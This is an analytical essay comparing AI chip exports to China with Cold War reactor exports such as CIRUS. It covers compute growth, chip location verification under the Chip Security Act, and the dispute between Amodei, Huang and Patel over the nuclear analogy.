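There is also good evidence that the controls encouraged China to replace foreign chips. Beijing wants domestic data centres to favour Huawei and other local suppliers, and it was prepared to leave H200s in storage to achieve this while Chinese companies were short of compute. If the report of 600,000 H200s is right, their combined calculating speed equalled that of about 760,000 Huawei 910Cs, more than Huawei planned to make in all of 2026. A government would be unlikely to give up that much compute unless it expected Washington to cut off supply again, as it had with the H20. Nvidia, which once had nine-tenths of the market, now tells investors to expect no revenue from China.

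But China wanted its own chips long before 2022. It set targets for domestic production in 2015, and Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. The controls gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, but made it harder for them to get memory and chipmaking machines. So far the supply shortage has mattered more, since Chinese developers were still renting and smuggling Nvidia chips four years after the first rules.

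## What imported reactors and imported AI chips share, and where they differ

### What corresponds to what

A reactor is a closer match for an AI chip than plutonium is. A chip produces computing time for years, and training a model uses up that time as a bomb uses up plutonium. Engineers calculate a reactor's plutonium from its megawatt-days, and DeepSeek similarly reported the training of V3 in chip-hours. People who compare AI with nuclear technology usually match chips with uranium or plutonium instead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI, and several of them propose controlling chips much as governments control fissile material.

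In this comparison, a chip corresponds to a reactor and a chip factory to the ability to build reactors. India agreed to take CIRUS in 1956 but had no production reactor of its own design until 1985. Chinese companies could likewise buy Nvidia's chips long before any Chinese factory could make comparable ones.

The choice of analogy affects what a supplier should worry about. A supplier who thinks of chips as plutonium will count them, since each shipment adds a fixed amount to the buyer's stock. One who thinks of them as reactors will care more about the terms of sale, because the buyer gets years of output and the supplier has little say after delivery, as Canada found at CIRUS. On a third view, the chip factory is the reactor, so the supplier should guard the chipmaking machines and might even sell finished chips to weaken the buyer's reasons for building factories. Similarly, cheap American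 enriched fuel helped to draw Sweden away from the kind of reactor that suited a weapons program. Selling chips has worked less well on China, which has limited imports of H200s to favour its own chipmakers.

For estimating the years that imports save, a chip is best treated as a reactor whose output needs no separate processing plant. India could not use the plutonium from CIRUS until the Trombay plant had separated it, and the program had slack after that. Chinese developers, however, use new chips immediately and want more, so a late delivery probably delays their models.

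### Useful life and the moving target

CIRUS made plutonium over a span of fifty years, and Dimona has been running since 1963. AI chips matter for less time, mainly because newer chips add so much more computing power. Epoch AI finds that a generation of Nvidia chips tends to supply less than half of all Nvidia computing power about four years after its introduction, even though the old chips still calculate as fast as they did when new.

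Suppose two suppliers walk away on the same day. One leaves behind a 40 MW reactor that manages 270 full-power days a year. The other leaves a stock of chips equal to the leader's. Neither buyer can get anything more, while the leader's compute grows 2.5-fold a year. After *t* years, the frozen stock is down to this share of the leader's:

*share = 1 ÷ 2.5ᵗ*

| Years since the supplier left | Plutonium made that year | Plutonium made since | Frozen chips as a share of the leader's |
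|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6 kg | 10.6 kg | 40 per cent |
| 2 | 10.6 kg | 21 kg | 16 per cent |
| 3 | 10.6 kg | 32 kg | 6.4 per cent |
| 5 | 10.6 kg | 53 kg | 1 per cent |
| 10 | 10.6 kg | 106 kg | 0.01 per cent |

The follower's share drops about sixteenfold in three years (2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 = 15.6). By then the reactor has made enough plutonium for five devices, and it makes as much in its tenth year as in its first. The last figure for chips is only an extrapolation, because growth at that rate is unlikely to continue for a decade.

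The growth rate comes from Epoch AI's estimate of 29 October 2026 that quarterly additions of AI computing capacity had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* defines these additions as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The figure covers worldwide sales, not any one developer's stock.

If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total stock eventually grows at that rate too. Epoch AI's figure for total capacity is close to this, at 2.6-fold growth in a year. A single developer can grow faster by taking a larger share of the market. Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, although spending is only a rough guide to computing power. Ownership is also a poor guide, because developers rent so much compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore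 gives separate estimates of how much compute exists, who owns it and who uses it.

Two other measures have grown faster, which suggests that 2.5-fold is a cautious choice. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts growth in the compute used to train the most notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

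| What the frozen stock is compared with | Growth a year | Drop in share after three years |
|---|---|---|
| All Nvidia computing power, since 2019 | 2.3-fold | 12-fold |
| AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 16-fold |
| Largest single data centre, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 35-fold |
| Compute used to train notable models, since 2010 | 4.1-fold | 69-fold |

A fixed stock of AI chips can keep doing the same work, but it falls behind as new models need more computing power. DeepSeek trained V3 in 54 days on 2,048 H800s, and as long as those chips worked, they could train another V3 every two months. A model one year further along the historical trend in training compute would take the same chips 221 days. A model two years further along would take two and a half years, and one three years further along would take ten.

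Better algorithms can make up some of the difference. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that most advances in AI had come from algorithms and not just from hardware. But algorithms help a follower keep up only if the leader doesn't have the same ones, and DeepSeek published many of its methods. If the follower alone doubled its efficiency every year, its effective share would fall about twofold in three years instead of sixteenfold. The result would be the same if it instead doubled its stock every year with domestically made chips.

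The amount of plutonium needed for a first bomb, by contrast, has not changed. About 6 kilograms was enough in 1967 and is enough now. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) argue that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is binary, because a state either has them or doesn't and even an old, crude one matters enormously, while the value of AI varies continuously with how well it performs. This distinction is mostly right, although nuclear states don't stop at the first bomb either, as Israel's later tritium production shows.

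### Dependence on the supplier, and copying

A chip can keep running without its supplier, as CIRUS did after the Canadian cut-off, as long as its owner has electricity, cooling and the software. A government could quarrel with its supplier once the reactor was finished, but an AI developer that wants to stay near the leaders depends on being able to buy or rent new chips every year or two.

Nvidia's software adds to this. Huang said that replacing a computing platform takes "an enormous amount of time and energy", so most people don't want to do it. Patel pointed out that Anthropic already runs its models on three makes of chip. Huang accepted that this was possible but said it took a lot of work. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model on Huawei's chips, even with Huawei's engineers present, which suggests that he is right about the difficulty.

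A chip factory depends on its suppliers more than a chip or a reactor does, because foreign firms have to service its machines. If the factory is the right comparison for the reactor, Chinese chipmakers are more vulnerable to a cut-off today than Trombay was in 1976.

Importing a reactor also helped the buyer learn to build one, as India's experience with CIRUS helped it build Dhruva. Nvidia's customers learn how to use its chips but little about how to make them, because the hardest part of manufacturing happens in a factory in Taiwan that they never enter.

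Huang thinks China can manage anyway. He told Patel that Huawei had just had its best year ever and had shipped "millions" of chips, and that a country with so much electricity can make up for older chips by using more of them. That number is hard to reconcile with Huawei's reported target of 400,000 Ascend chips for 2025, unless he was including other products or earlier years. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI chips* also cast doubt on his view. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Since 2022 about 72 per cent of all AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself.

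A trained AI model is much easier to copy than the chips used to train it. The model is a file, and anyone who obtains it can run it without repeating the training. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues listed this among the limits of their comparison between compute and uranium. Another limit is that chips are harder to detect because they aren't radioactive. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, trailed closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. A follower with few chips can therefore have a fairly recent model, though it still needs chips to run many copies. India had no equivalent way to get plutonium without a reactor.

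### Conditions on use

India's promise of peaceful use was weak, but outsiders could at least look for physical signs of a breach, such as frequent refuelling. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published the argument that nuclear technology has clear lines between peaceful and military use, at bomb-grade enrichment and at reprocessing, and that AI has no such line. This overstates how clear the nuclear lines are, since India could present its Trombay reprocessing plant as a step towards breeder reactors. The claim about AI is right, because the same chips can train a model to write advertisements or to find security flaws in software, and nothing like fuel burnup shows afterwards which they were used for.

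Once a buyer owns the chips, a seller can do little to enforce a condition on their use. It can screen the buyer beforehand and ask who will have remote access, as under the American rules for H200s. It might also enforce a condition on where the chips are. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act for this purpose on 9 May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later, according to Mulligan (2025), *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The original bill would require chips to have a means of verifying their location before export, and would require exporters to report diversion or tampering, according to AGORA's summary, *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions a periodic check-in with a server as one option for verification.

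The check can rely on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less puts the chip at most 1,000 kilometres away. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow reply is weaker evidence, because ordinary network delays can also cause one. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s.

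The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, which opposes the bill, argues that mandatory location features would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. Chip companies also seem to dislike the bill, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which quotes Huang as saying that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". He has since acknowledged the smuggling to the Senate. Supporters reply, in the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, that the bill expressly does not require kill switches or geofencing. In June, Huizenga (2026), one of the House sponsors, drafted an amendment that starts more gently, with a government assessment of possible mechanisms and incentives for the industry to adopt them.

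Location checks on AI chips are meant to detect smuggling, which was never a problem with reactors. India's 40 MW reactor at Trombay could not be smuggled out, and its location was well known. The dispute was over what India did with it. A location check can correctly place a chip in Malaysia, but it doesn't show who is using the chip remotely from Beijing or what they are training.

A company that rents out computing knows more about its customers. It can see who pays, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, and it can refuse a job or reduce the customer's allowance. Canada had no comparable knowledge or control at CIRUS. But the provider still can't easily tell what a model is for, and customers can hide behind intermediaries. The American rule of November 2026 depends on the amount of compute and where the customer's parent company is based, rather than on the model's purpose,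 and a provider has some chance of checking both.

### Withdrawing access

France could have stopped Osirak by withholding fuel, but Canada could not stop CIRUS that way. Chips that a buyer owns are like CIRUS, because Washington can block future sales but can't switch off chips it has already let through. The Chip Security Act would not change that, since Nvidia and the bill's supporters both say they don't want kill switches.

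A provider of rented computing can cut a customer off almost at once. Moonshot expects to take twice as long between major models without overseas compute, so it is far more vulnerable to a cutoff than the owner of a finished reactor. Renting alone does not make a company weak. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute too, on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*; however, its own government is not trying to stop it from renting.

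Cutting off a customer does not take away what it has already made. The Soviet Union recovered the plutonium in used reactor fuel by taking the fuel back. But a customer who rents AI chips takes the trained model and leaves the provider with the chips, as if Canada had kept the CIRUS reactor and let India take the plutonium.

The country that hosts a data centre also has some power over it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei warns that governments could in principle expropriate data centres on their territory and use the AI running there. He worries less about this than about China, which develops leading models itself.

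### The argument over the nuclear comparison

Amodei also made the best-known nuclear comparison. At Davos in January 2026, he said that shipping advanced chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). In his essay, he compares defending such sales as a win for American technology to boasting that Boeing made the missile casings.

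A chip isn't a weapon, so the comparison is wrong if taken literally, but the essay's argument doesn't depend on it. Amodei writes that chips and chipmaking tools are the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and that China is several years behind in making leading chips in quantity. He expects the critical period for building such AI to fall within those years. Each generation of AI can then help design the next, so whoever is ahead may become very hard to catch. On this reasoning, a delay of a few years now is worth far more than the same delay at another time. The argument is good if his dates are right, but if the critical period comes after Chinese factories have caught up, the delay will have come too early to matter much.

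Patel, who told Huang he was playing devil's advocate, argued that more compute lets a developer train a better model and run more copies of it, and that a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. This argument doesn't depend on a single decisive moment. His example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Because an American company built such a model first, it could hold the model back while others repaired their systems. Patel compared compute to enriched uranium, which also has good and bad uses and which, he said, the United States doesn't want to send to other countries.

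The United States sold enriched uranium as reactor fuel, with conditions attached, to buyers including India and Taiwan. The nuclear precedent therefore supports conditional supply at least as well as it supports refusal. Hatz describes O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which borrows from this period. Participating states would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies of key inputs to states that stayed out.

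Huang called Patel's comparison "a lousy analogy" and said Nvidia was selling "a chip that they can make themselves". He argued that China already has enough compute to train a model like Mythos, and that refusing to sell gives Huawei a huge protected market. Chinese open models would then run best on Chinese chips, he argued, and would spread the use of those chips to other countries. At Stanford, he called the comparison with atomic bombs "stupid", according to Tom's Hardware (*Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*).

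Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be good enough to beat Huawei's if China would do just as well without them. Huang answered that people without a better choice take the only one they have. His answer is coherent, but he concedes that Nvidia's chips are the better choice, which was Patel's worry. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, adds that Huawei cannot take over the market soon because China has severely limited capacity to make even much worse chips. The chief executives of Nvidia and Anthropic both have a commercial interest here, since Nvidia wants to sell to Chinese developers and Anthropic competes with them.

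Later evidence partly supports both Huang and Patel. The leading open-weight model in Epoch AI's October comparison came from the Chinese company Z.AI, and its cyber capabilities matched those the best closed models had six or seven months earlier, around the time of the interview. Huang was right that Chinese developers could reach a high level with the compute they had. But six months is also enough time to repair a lot of software, and Patel wanted to keep that advantage.

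Much of the disagreement is about whether the AI race has an end. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Huang dismissed the idea of "a race with an endpoint". If he is right, imported chips lose their relative value quickly and a sale gives less lasting help than a reactor did. But an endless race also weakens Huang's case, because a follower always needs new chips, which makes withholding them more effective. If Amodei is right that some level of AI is decisive, a chip is more like CIRUS, because the buyer can keep using it to work towards that level however far ahead the leader is.

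Horowitz and Kahn offer the fullest rebuttal of the nuclear comparison. Besides the point about continuous value, they argue that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology and no excludable input, meaning one that suppliers can keep from others. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies will in time learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Horowitz and Kahn contrast this with the scarce materials of the nuclear age, but plutonium does not fit that contrast well because it is not a scarce mineral. India made it from its own natural uranium once it had a reactor. Suppliers could mostly withhold only equipment and help, and doing so became less effective as followers learned to build their own plants.

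Horowitz and Kahn see some value in export controls because they give a country time before its competitors catch up, but they think the important question is how the country uses that time. Most of Amodei's case is compatible with this, though he thinks the window may decide the outcome. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence could make the window decisive, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

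Hatz argues more modestly that the analogy is useful even where the two technologies differ, partly as a source of warnings. One warning she cites comes from a study by Boudreaux and colleagues of the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control. They concluded that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Indian diplomats objected to the Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds.
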